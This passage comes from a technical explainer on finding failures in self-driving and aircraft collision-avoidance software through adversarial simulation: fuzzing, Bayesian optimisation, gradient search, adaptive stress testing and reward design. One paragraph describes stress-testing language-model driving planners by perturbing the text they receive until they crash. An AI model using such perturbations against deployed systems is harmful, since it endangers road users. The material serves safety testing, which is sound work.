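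The most informative kind of access provides gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each number in the scenario changed slightly. In run 4, the gradient shows that starting 0.1 seconds later, or walking 0.1 metres per second slower, would each reduce the gap by about 1.1 metres. The tester learns this from one run instead of trying each change separately, which matters much more with several hundred parameters than with two. However, many simulators and driving systems cannot supply gradients.

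### Random sampling

Random sampling ignores this feedback and draws each scenario independently. The formula behind Kalra and Paddock's test mileages also gives the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. For the crosswalk, that number is 61. If only one scenario in 100,000 failed, it would be about 300,000, which would take one machine two years at three and a half minutes per run.

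Random sampling is still useful because it does not depend on a well-chosen score, its runs can all be done in parallel, and it provides a baseline for judging more sophisticated methods. When failures are common, random sampling can be hard to outperform.

### Genetic algorithms and fuzzing

Fuzzing is an old method of testing software by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until it fails. For driving systems, the inputs are scenarios, and many fuzzers alter them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding and selection.

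Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, applied this approach to Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Each scenario was a list of manoeuvres for every other vehicle, such as changing lane or accelerating to a given speed. Their score was the lowest value during the run of

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far a vehicle can travel before it hits something and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop with firm but comfortable braking. The search began with a population of random scenarios that were safe at the start, and then repeated these steps:

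1. Run every scenario and compute its score.
2. Choose which scenarios survive by a weighted lottery that favours the dangerous ones but leaves the others a small chance.
3. With probability 0.4, swap a vehicle between two scenarios.
4. With probability 0.3, replace one manoeuvre with a random one.

The lottery keeps some weak scenarios because one of their vehicles may become dangerous when combined with different vehicles. Li and colleagues added two other features to the search. When a scenario came close to a crash, a "local fuzzer" paused the main search and tried many small variations of that scenario. When the scores stopped improving on the average of the last five generations, the search restarted. It drew 1,000 random candidates and kept those whose vehicle paths differed most from the scenarios already tried. This comparison required no simulation.

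Li and colleagues gave each method ten hours on a simulated freeway and ten on a city street. AV-FUZZER found 13 crashes, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning found five, and random fuzzing found one. A simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so 20 hours allowed only about 330 runs, which made the choice of scenarios important. In one of the crashes, a car overtook the ego vehicle closely, cut in and slowed down. Apollo had detected the car but did not foresee the cut-in, and the ego vehicle hit it from behind. Li and colleagues point to a similar crash that Pony.ai had reported from Fremont, California.

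The totals are small and the version of Apollo is long out of date, so the results are better evidence about the search method than about Apollo today. Other fuzzers of that period guided the search differently. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) added a neural network to the evolutionary search, and *DriveFuzz* used measures of driving quality. *DriveFuzz* found 30 new bugs in two driving systems and three more in the simulator, so a reported failure may not be the driving system's fault.

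### Bayesian optimisation

When each run is slow, it pays to think longer about which one to do next. Bayesian optimisation fits a cheap stand-in model to the scores so far and searches that model instead of the simulator. The usual stand-in is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ for any untried scenario and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the scenarios already tried. One common rule picks the scenario with the lowest value of

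$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours the unknown. Take $\kappa = 2$ and two candidates. The stand-in predicts a gap of 6 metres for one, with an uncertainty of 1, and 9 metres for the other, with an uncertainty of 4. Their values are 4 and 1, so the simulator runs the second candidate, even though its predicted gap is larger, because it could turn out much worse. The new result goes into the stand-in model, and the cycle repeats.

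In *AdvSim*, Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with other black-box searches. For each recorded scene, the search altered one vehicle's acceleration and steering within physical limits, and a lidar simulator updated the ego vehicle's sensor data to match. Bayesian optimisation produced collisions in 28.5 per cent of scenes with 75 queries per scene. A genetic algorithm reached 23.3 per cent with 1,600 queries, and a simple random search reached 14.7 per cent with 100.

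These tests were open-loop. The driving system received one second of lidar data and produced a single five-second plan, which the testers played out against the altered traffic. A real driving system would replan many times in those five seconds and might correct its mistake, so a collision in these tests is weaker evidence of failure than a closed-loop crash. However, the testers never let the altered vehicle cross the path that the human driver had taken, so a safe path always existed.

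Gaussian processes scale poorly with the number of parameters and past runs, as Corso and colleagues note. This is consistent with a later closed-loop comparison in which the adversary had to choose at least 160 numbers per scenario. Bayesian optimisation found collisions in 65 per cent of scenarios and random search in 67 per cent. *AdvSim* therefore probably succeeded with 75 queries largely because its search space was small, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason.

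### Gradients and trajectories

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) made the closed-loop comparison in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Its adversary set the steering and acceleration of each surrounding vehicle four times a second for 20 seconds, which takes 160 numbers for one vehicle and 640 for four. A search that tries one change at a time makes little progress with so many numbers, so *KING* used gradients.

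CARLA's physics does not supply gradients. Hanselmann and colleagues replaced it, for this purpose only, with the bicycle model, a standard set of equations that treats a car as having one front wheel and one back wheel. It computes the next state of the traffic from the present state and the vehicles' actions, $s_{t+1} = \kappa(s_t, a_t)$. Because the equations are smooth, the effect of an action on the cost at the next step follows from the chain rule:

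$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \kappa(s_t, a_t)}{\partial a_t}$$

Repeating this backwards through the run shows how a small change in an adversary's steering at second 3 would change its distance to the ego vehicle at second 8. The cost $C$ has three parts. It falls as the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary shrinks, and rises if adversaries come too close to each other or to the edge of the road.

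A change in an adversary's path also has an indirect effect, because the ego vehicle detects it and reacts. The driving system reacts in every simulated run, but *KING* leaves this effect out of the gradient, so the method needs no access to the system's internals. Hanselmann and colleagues tested it on 80 routes with one, two and four adversaries, and allowed each search 180 seconds on one graphics processor. They counted a collision only if the adversaries stayed on the road and did not hit each other.

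| Search method | Scenarios with a collision | Average computing time to reach 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 9.7 seconds |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 14.3 seconds |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 68.3% | 8.2 seconds |
| Gradients with both effects | 75.8% | 16.1 seconds |
| *KING*, direct effect only | 82.5% | 7.8 seconds |

The complete gradient did worse than the shortcut because it took longer to compute. In 180 seconds, the search could complete about 55 rounds of improvement with the complete gradient and about 95 with the shortcut. *KING* was hardly faster than the evolutionary method at reaching the first half of the collisions, so its advantage was in the harder scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect effect to matter more as driving systems become more robust.

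A rule-based expert driver with perfect knowledge of the traffic could not find a solution to about a fifth of the scenarios that *KING* produced with four adversaries. A high collision rate is therefore not enough to judge a search by, since the adversary can raise it by making collisions unavoidable for the ego vehicle.

### Searching with knowledge of the system's interior

Recent work uses more information from inside the driving system. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning module of Apollo 7.0 with a genetic algorithm whose starting scenarios were derived from the planner's code. Apollo sorts every traffic situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign, and plans differently for each. The code permits 80 transitions between types, including staying in the same type. Kim and colleagues could test 30 of these on the available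 maps. They combined the transitions with 32 ways one other vehicle might interfere, which gave 712 starting scenarios. The algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed.

The search produced 20,635 tests and 520 hazardous outcomes, which Kim and colleagues traced by hand to 15 root causes. In 407 of the outcomes, the car stopped permanently or failed to complete a task such as an emergency stop. Another 91 belong to categories that mix collisions with cars that got stuck, and 22 belong to categories made up entirely of collisions.

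One of the causes shows why knowing the code helps. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign routine can remove the wall. If the system recalculated its route just after the front of the car had crossed the line, it no longer classed the situation as a stop sign, so the wall stayed in place and the car didn't move. Kim and colleagues fixed four of the 15 causes, including this one, and the problems disappeared in later tests without apparent side effects.

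In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults and random testing found four. Removing either the code-based scenarios or the genetic algorithm left seven. Both parts seem to help, though differences of three faults could owe something to luck. The score itself is open to criticism. It is a weighted sum of the average distance to the other vehicle, the average distance from the lane centre and the average error in heading:

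$$\text{score} = \omega_0\,\overline{d}_{\text{vehicle}} + \omega_1\,\overline{d}_{\text{lane}} + \omega_2\,\overline{\theta}$$

An average distance can hide a near miss. A vehicle that stays 30 metres away for 19 seconds and comes within 1 metre for one second has an average distance of 28.6 metres, so by that measure it looks safer than one that follows harmlessly at 25 metres throughout. AV-FUZZER avoids this problem by using the worst moment instead of the average.

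Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, argue that no score based on outcomes is enough, because different faults can produce the same score. One driving system may crash because it noticed a car too late, and another because it saw the car and dithered. Their method looks for signs of the cause in each frame of a run:

- **Misplaced attention:** the share of the image regions influencing the decision that lie outside the road, the lane markings and the relevant vehicles.
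- **Uncertainty:** how widely the steering, throttle and brake commands vary when the network processes the same frame several times with small random changes.
- **Unstable control:** how abruptly the commands change from one frame to the next.

A weighted sum of these signs identifies the most suspicious stretches of the run. A model that handles images and text then labels each stretch as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and describes the probable cause. A language model writes new scenarios aimed at that cause, and the simulator rejects any that break physical limits or traffic rules. In one example, a car approached on the wrong side of the road. The driving system kept a little throttle on and steered almost straight until the last frame, when it braked fully. The diagnosis was hesitation, so the new scenarios required early braking.

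Do and colleagues retrained four driving systems on such scenarios and tested them in five kinds of dangerous situation. Average success rates rose from 22–37 per cent to 86–93 per cent. Retraining instead on scenarios from LLM-Attacker, a competing generator based on language models, brought them to 58–70 per cent.

The gap is large, but it does not show how much the internal evidence contributed, because Do and colleagues did not test their method without it. They also do not describe how they kept the retraining scenarios separate from the test scenarios. The experiment measures how useful the scenarios are for training, and a method could do well at that without finding more distinct faults. Some direct evidence suggests that the attention signal identifies image regions that affect steering. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions in a 13-frame sequence, the steering changed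 clearly, while covering random patches had almost no effect.

### How searches go wrong

A search can get stuck on a harmless scenario that scores as dangerous. Suppose the crosswalk search can delay the pedestrian by up to six seconds and scores each run by the closest distance, in any direction, between the car and the pedestrian. The car passes the crosswalk at four seconds. Its side comes within a metre of a pedestrian who waits on the kerb until second five, which scores better than the 5.5 metres of run 5. Starting half a second earlier or later, or walking faster, doesn't change that distance, so the search stays at what is called a local optimum.

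AV-FUZZER's fresh starts are one remedy. Another is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse scenario in order to get away. It moves from a score $c$ to a worse score $c'$ with probability

$$e^{-\beta(c' - c)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the search accepts a scenario that is one metre worse about 37 per cent of the time. Testers usually raise $\beta$ as the search proceeds, so that it explores widely at first and accepts worse scenarios less often later.

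Searches also find the same fault repeatedly. When Li and colleagues extended their AV-FUZZER search from 20 hours to 200, the number of crashes rose from 13 to 59, but all 59 were variants of the five types found in the first 20 hours. The 520 hazards reported in SafePlanner had 15 causes. At the illustrative $200 per investigation used earlier, examining all 520 separately would cost $104,000, or nearly $7,000 per cause. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of a test programme, and a feedback search tends to inflate it because crashes are easiest to find in scenarios similar to those that have already caused one.

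Testers can reward scenarios that differ from earlier ones, but a new scenario may still expose the same fault. Testers can also measure which parts of the code have run. Kim and colleagues found that Apollo never used the stage of an unprotected right turn in which it should creep into the junction, because the car's configured speed always exceeded a threshold. More scenarios of the same kind would not have tested that code.

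A search produces scenarios tailored to the software version it tested. If engineers correct the crosswalk system so that it brakes when the pedestrian leaves the kerb, the gap becomes $33 - 11s$, which is at least 11 metres for every allowed start time, so the saved scenario no longer ends in a collision. Engineers can still use it to check that the old fault has not come back, but it was not chosen to reveal any new faults the correction may have introduced.

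Hanselmann and colleagues measured this effect. They set aside a group of *KING* scenarios, all of which had made their original driving system crash. After further training on ordinary traffic alone, the system's collision rate on these scenarios fell from 100 to 57 per cent. But on a separate set of hand-made intersection scenarios, its collision rate rose slightly, from 17.5 to 19.5 per cent. Much of the apparent improvement came from driving differently from the version the scenarios were designed to attack. When they added dangerous scenarios to the training, the rates fell to 29 per cent on the *KING* set and 8 per cent at the intersections.

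Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across driving systems. Scenes designed against their simplest system made their strongest one collide in only 6.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.5 per cent in unaltered traffic. Scenes designed against the strongest system made the other three collide in 22 to 26 per cent of cases. A developer therefore has to repeat the search for each release, since a high pass rate on old failures may only mean that the software has changed.

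## Training an adversary by reinforcement learning

The searches described so far mostly fix a scenario before the run starts, and the other road users then follow a set script. In reinforcement learning, the adversary learns a rule for choosing its next move based on its current situation, so it can respond to the ego vehicle during the run.

In the made-up crosswalk search, the collision came from a pedestrian who left the kerb after 1.5 seconds and walked at 0.5 metres per second. Suppose a new version of the driving system approaches crosswalks at half the speed, 5.5 metres per second, but still ignores anyone outside its path. The scripted pedestrian now enters the path when the car is about 25 metres away, and the car stops in time. But if the pedestrian waits until the car is 12 metres away and then walks at the same speed, they enter the path when the car is one metre away, and the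 car needs 2.75 metres to stop. An adversary that has learned to wait for the car would still cause the crash, while the script would cause it only with a new start time.

Scripts also limit what the other road users can do. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) discusses a tester who simulates thousands of pedestrians crossing in a straight line at different speeds. Such a test is easy to run, but it never includes a pedestrian whose winding path leads through a sensor's blind spot.

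### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the learner is in some state, which at a crosswalk might be the position and speed of the pedestrian relative to the car. It chooses an action, such as speeding up or turning. The simulator then advances one step and returns a number called the reward. The learner's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the goal is to find the policy that earns the highest total reward over the run.

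Research on self-driving often uses reinforcement learning to train the car. Here the learner controls the pedestrian and the sensor errors, and the driving system is a fixed part of its environment. The tester sets the reward, which determines what kind of failure the learner looks for.

### The origin in aircraft collision avoidance

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

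The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state. The method therefore asks very little of the simulator, only three functions:

- **Initialize** returns the simulator to its starting state.
- **Step** moves it forward by one time step, and reports how probable that step was and whether a failure has occurred.
- **IsTerminal** reports whether the run is over, because of a failure or because time has run out.

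The adversary controls the simulator through its random numbers. The simulator generates these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The adversary chooses a seed for each step, which determines how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction. It can also return to any earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds, without reading the program's internal state.

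The original reward at each step was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure has occurred} \\ -\infty & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log P(\text{step}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, but reinforcement learning adds rewards. Each step's reward is therefore the natural logarithm of its probability, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product. Suppose two runs both end in failure. One has steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other has three steps with probability 0.3 each. Their products are 0.025 and 0.027, and their total rewards are −3.69 and −3.61, so the second run is more probable and has the higher total reward.

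The infinite penalty had the same problem as a crash flag, because every run without a failure got the same score. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a large penalty that grows with the miss distance, which is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

To choose the seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from computer programs that play Go. It builds a tree of the choices tried so far. From each state $s$ in the tree, it follows the choice $a$ with the highest value of

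$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward that has followed the choice, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and $N(s,a)$ the number of times the search has tried that choice there. The second term favours neglected choices. With $c = 100$ and 100 visits, a seed tried 50 times with an average of −600 scores −570, and a seed tried only five times with an average of −650 scores −554, so the search tries the second one again. When it reaches a state outside the tree, it adds the state, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the result to update the averages along the way.

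The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. These percentages are not failure rates, because the two-aircraft encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the three-aircraft ones began with the aircraft converging on a single point. The search also does not prove that the other 82 two-aircraft encounters are safe.

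In several of the failures, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In encounters between three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to a commercial flight management system under development.

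### The reward at the crosswalk

Koren and colleagues brought the method to cars with the crosswalk scenario described at the start, where the adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors. Its reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10000 - 1000 \times \text{distance} & \text{if the run ends without a crash} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

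The distance is the gap in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end of the run. The last step scores −15,000 if the gap is five metres and −12,000 if it is two, so the adversary learns early in training to bring the pedestrian closer.

$M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an action is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. An adversary that leaves the pedestrian on a steady course and adds no sensor error receives no penalty. The penalty is 1.10 for an action two standard deviations from the average and 1.79 for one five standard deviations away.

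These step penalties are tiny compared with 10,000. The adversary therefore does best by causing a crash of any kind, and can then raise its total only by making the crash less unusual. It scores higher when a pedestrian wanders slightly into the car's path than when one sprints and swerves, provided both get hit.

But the formula is only a rough substitute for probability. Under a bell curve, the logarithm of the probability density falls with $M^2/2$, so one extreme action is much less likely than several mild ones. For example, a pedestrian is about 400 times more likely to make four changes of one standard deviation each than to make a single change of four standard deviations and none in the other three steps. Yet the reward penalizes the single change less, at 1.61 compared with 2.77 for the four small ones. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020)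 recommends a step reward based on the logarithm of the action's probability, which would avoid this reversal.

### What the crosswalk search found

The driving model under test ignored pedestrians who had not yet entered the road. Koren and colleagues searched for crashes with tree search and with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The network received the pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car and produced an average action, and the adversary drew its action from a bell curve around that average. Training made actions more probable if they led to a higher total reward than usual from the same state, and limited how far each update could change the policy.

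The table shows how many times each method called the Step function, which took most of the computing time, and the total reward of the crash it found. A reward closer to zero means a less unusual crash.

| Variant | Tree search: calls | Tree search: reward | Same crash without sensor noise | Deep learning: calls | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the kerb | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
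| One pedestrian, two metres further back | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found the less unusual crash every time. Much of its lead came from sensor noise (fourth column). Tree search worked through random seeds, so it could not set the noise to exactly zero, and small errors that did nothing to cause the crash added up over the run. Without these errors, the two methods had similar results in the first variant, but deep learning kept a clear lead with two pedestrians. Tree search used one seed to control both pedestrians, so it could not easily move one without moving the other.

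The comparison of computing effort is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent of the calls that tree search did. That holds for the first and third variants, but in the second it needed 43 per cent. They also multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100, to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million calls to find a crash in the three variants. Compared with that, deep learning needed about a sixth and a sixteenth as many calls in the first and third variants, and 43 times as many in the second. It also had more information, because the network read positions and speeds directly from the simulator. The results support using deep learning when crashes are hard to find, but tree search can be quicker when they are easy to find.

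The second variant, the easy case, was also the most useful for engineers. The pedestrian only had to keep walking at a steady pace to get hit, which is why the reward was so close to zero. The car ignored the pedestrian until it was too late, and Koren and colleagues suggest making it take account of pedestrians beyond the kerb. They blame the pedestrian in the other two variants. In the first, for example, tree search found a collision in which the pedestrian almost stopped and then turned sharply into the car. The reward counted every collision as a success, and excluding those where the car was not at fault requires a different reward.

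### One adversary for many starting positions

That network learned to cause a crash from one starting position, but a tester would want to know about many. Koren and Kochenderfer started the car between about 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk, at 8 to 14 metres per second, and also varied the pedestrian's position and speed. Splitting each of the five quantities into two ranges gives 32 combinations, and splitting each into three gives 243. Each combination would need its own training run.

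They trained a single network on random starting positions instead. The network received the starting position and its own previous action, and kept a memory of its earlier actions. It did not need to observe the car, because the simulator was deterministic and the adversary's past actions determined how the car had responded. This makes the network easy to attach to a closed simulator, but what it learned about the car is specific to the version it trained against.

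The single network caused crashes in 25 of the 32 combinations when tested at the centre of each. Separate networks of the same general design, each trained for one centre, caused crashes in 30, and tree search did so in 21. However, the single network's crashes were less unusual on average, and it caused a crash in all 32 combinations when it could start anywhere within each one. The least unusual crash of all came from a starting position that the fixed grid did not include.

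### Comparing two versions of a system

Developers often want to know what a new release has made worse. Ordinary stress testing is a slow way to find out because it also returns all the failures the old version had. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues run the new and old systems in parallel simulators with the same seeds. The adversary searches for a run in which the new system fails and the old one does not.

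Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the reward for the whole run. It has a part for how the two runs end and a part for how likely they are:

$$\underbrace{\left(R_E \text{ or } -d_{\text{new}}\right) - \left(R_E \text{ or } -d_{\text{old}}\right)}_{\text{outcomes}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \left(\log \rho_{\text{new},t} + \log \rho_{\text{old},t}\right)}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

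Each bracket equals the fixed bonus $R_E$ if that system fails and $-d$ if it does not, where $d$ is its miss distance. The probability of each step is $\rho$. With a bonus of 10,000, a run in which the new system fails and the old one misses by three metres earns 10,003 for its outcome. If both fail, the run earns nothing for its outcome.

They searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS, the older system it was to replace, did not. The search kept the ten best runs from each encounter, and 28 of these 27,000 runs ended in a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. The reverse search found 39 runs that ended in a near-collision only under TCAS. Many of the runs were similar, so the number of different starting situations is a better comparison. It showed a larger difference, with 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. These counts are not crash rates, but they favour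 ACAS X, as do separate simulations of large sets of encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 per cent.

The individual cases showed where ACAS X, the newer system, was weaker than TCAS. ACAS X waits longer before issuing an alert, which spares pilots many unnecessary ones. In some encounters with aircraft climbing or descending very fast, TCAS gave its instructions earlier and avoided the conflict, while the ACAS X instruction came too late. The designers had to judge whether preventing these rare failures justified more alerts in other encounters.

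For a car, the old software release would take the place of TCAS. The usual way to check an update is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. To save effort, engineers often rerun only the tests for the parts of the program that changed. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that this is unsafe for autonomous systems, because the effects of a change spread to other parts of the program. For instance, a small improvement in detecting pedestrians might change how hard the planner brakes in traffic with no pedestrians.

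*Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method that turns a known failure into a family of similar scenarios, which engineers can rerun after an update to check whether it fixed the underlying fault or only prevented the original crash. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) presents a search for scenarios in which the new version of a system behaves better or worse than the old one. Differential stress testing adds a preference for likely scenarios.

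A differential result still needs checking by hand. The two simulators share seeds, but once the cars behave differently, other road users can behave differently too, even with the same seed. If the new version brakes and the old one does not, the pedestrian may step back in one simulator and walk on in the other, so the old version may have avoided the crash because its pedestrian was more careful.

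### Learned adversaries against end-to-end systems

End-to-end systems are harder to attack this way because the simulator has to supply sensor data at every step. *STA* (2026) describes an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to attack driving policies of this kind. The policies take a camera image, the car's speed and its route, and produce steering and throttle commands. The adversary receives those commands but has no access to the policy's internals. It trained for 800,000 steps in CARLA and could attack at most 30 times in a run of up to 50 steps. The method uses this limit instead of a probability model, so the result measures how well a policy withstands interference and does not show which failure is most likely.

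Another approach gives the adversary less freedom. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests two end-to-end systems, UniAD and VAD, by first running them in normal traffic and then choosing a dangerous but plausible path for another vehicle. A generative model turns the new traffic into camera images for a second run. In one example at an intersection, both systems passed safely in the first run and crashed in the second. In discussions for *From Research to Practice* (2026), people who test driving systems in industry liked the generated images but worried about the complexity of the whole setup.

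*RiskStage* (2026) gives collision rates for a method that generates dangerous scenes without reinforcement learning. UniAD's planned path led to a collision in 2.46 per cent of cases in the original scenes and 19.51 per cent in the adversarial ones. Further training on various mixtures of data lowered the adversarial rate to 16.94 per cent at best. These were open-loop tests, so they may overstate the danger.

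Open-loop results can also mislead in the other direction. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that additional training on dangerous scenes cut UniAD's planned collisions at three seconds from 9.64 to 3.63 per cent. In a separate closed-loop test, its collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent, and its rate in head-on encounters rose from 90.2 to 94.0 per cent.

An adversary can also target driving systems built on language models. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025) applies adaptive stress testing with tree search to the text the planner receives. The adversary varies the reported sensor readings and the wording of the instructions until the planner becomes very uncertain or crashes the car.

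Whether reinforcement learning is worth the effort depends on the scenario. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with cross-entropy search, which samples many variations of a scripted manoeuvre, keeps the most dangerous and samples the next batch near them. The adversary drove a car ahead of the others and had to make them crash into each other while staying safe itself. The system under test was a rule-based cruise control that could change lanes, not an end-to-end system.

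| Scenario | Method | Failures in 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane line of cars | Cross-entropy search | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane line of cars | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy search | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

The last column is derived from the two before it. Chang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as more efficient on the highway, which is true per run but not per hour of simulation. In a single lane, the scripted search did much better, perhaps because the script already contained the right kind of manoeuvre. The learned adversary didn't start from a script, which is its main advantage when the tester doesn't know what a dangerous manoeuvre would look like. Its highway failures also scored higher for risk, a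 measure that includes the cars' speed at collision.

### How the behaviour model decides what is likely

Adaptive stress testing finds the most likely failure according to a model of how people and sensors behave. In the aircraft tests, that model came from a large set of radar recordings, but it overestimated how often sudden manoeuvres happen because it left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore treated several of the failures as even rarer than they had calculated.

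The crosswalk model had a much weaker basis. Koren and colleagues set the variance of its bell curve at 0.1 for both the pedestrian's forward acceleration and the sensor errors, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. A person who starts walking from a standstill probably accelerates at about 1 metre per second squared. In this model, that is a rare event, more than three standard deviations from the average.

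Changing the model's assumed numbers can change which failure the search selects. Suppose one crash requires a single pedestrian acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and another requires a single sensor error of 0.6 metres in position. In the model, the acceleration is 3.2 standard deviations from the average and the error is 1.9, so the search selects the sensor fault. If the variance of the acceleration were 1 instead of 0.1, the acceleration would be only one standard deviation from the average, and the search would select the pedestrian's movement. Engineers might then repair a different part of the car first.

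The model also treats each time step as independent of the last. An error of two standard deviations that lasts for ten steps therefore counts as ten separate unlikely events, with a combined density about 500 million times lower than for no error. But a single fault, such as a badly mounted sensor, would cause the same error at all ten steps. A search based on this model will tend to miss lasting faults, even if they are common in real cars.

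Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is not the most likely one. They add that finding the most likely failure would put an upper limit on how likely any other failure could be. Estimating a crash rate requires other methods, such as dense reinforcement learning, because the rate depends on the total of all failures.

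## Separating faults of the driving system from unavoidable crashes

An adversary that is rewarded for crashes often learns to ram the ego vehicle, like the crosswalk pedestrian who turned sharply into it. Engineers learn little from such a crash, because no reasonable change to the driving system would have prevented it. They need valid failures, which happen in plausible scenarios and which the driving system could reasonably have avoided.

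*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) showed that ordinary stress testing may find few faults in the driving system. The study extended the crosswalk scenario to two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians, one on each side of the road. A car failed if it came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25 failures that the search found with the ordinary stress-testing reward, the leading car stopped well short of the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then ran up to the car.

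### Changing what the adversary earns

Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward, in separate experiments. One drew on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. RSS defines a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it. When two road users are closer than both distances allow, each has to make a "proper response", and anyone who fails to is responsible for the resulting crash. A car that gets too close to someone ahead has to brake. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the car has responded properly as long as it did not move sideways towards them.

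With the new reward, a crash counted as a success only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. The adversary also received a penalty for every run that ended without such a crash. Corso and colleagues explain that improper driving should guide the search towards crashes, but their printed formula raises the penalty as improper driving increases. This is probably a misprint, since the results moved in the intended direction.

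They trained one adversary with each reward on the single-pedestrian scenario and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. With the RSS reward, every crash involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one crash, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight on when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

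The other change gave the adversary a bonus for crashes unlike those it had already found. To compare two paths, the method divides each into $n$ segments, finds the centre $c^i$ of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert$$

In the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, the bonus changed the 25 failures considerably. The leading car braked too little for a pedestrian in four of them, and the second car came too close to the first in six. Pedestrians still caused the other 15, because the bonus rewards variety regardless of fault. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

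### How much room the ego vehicle needs

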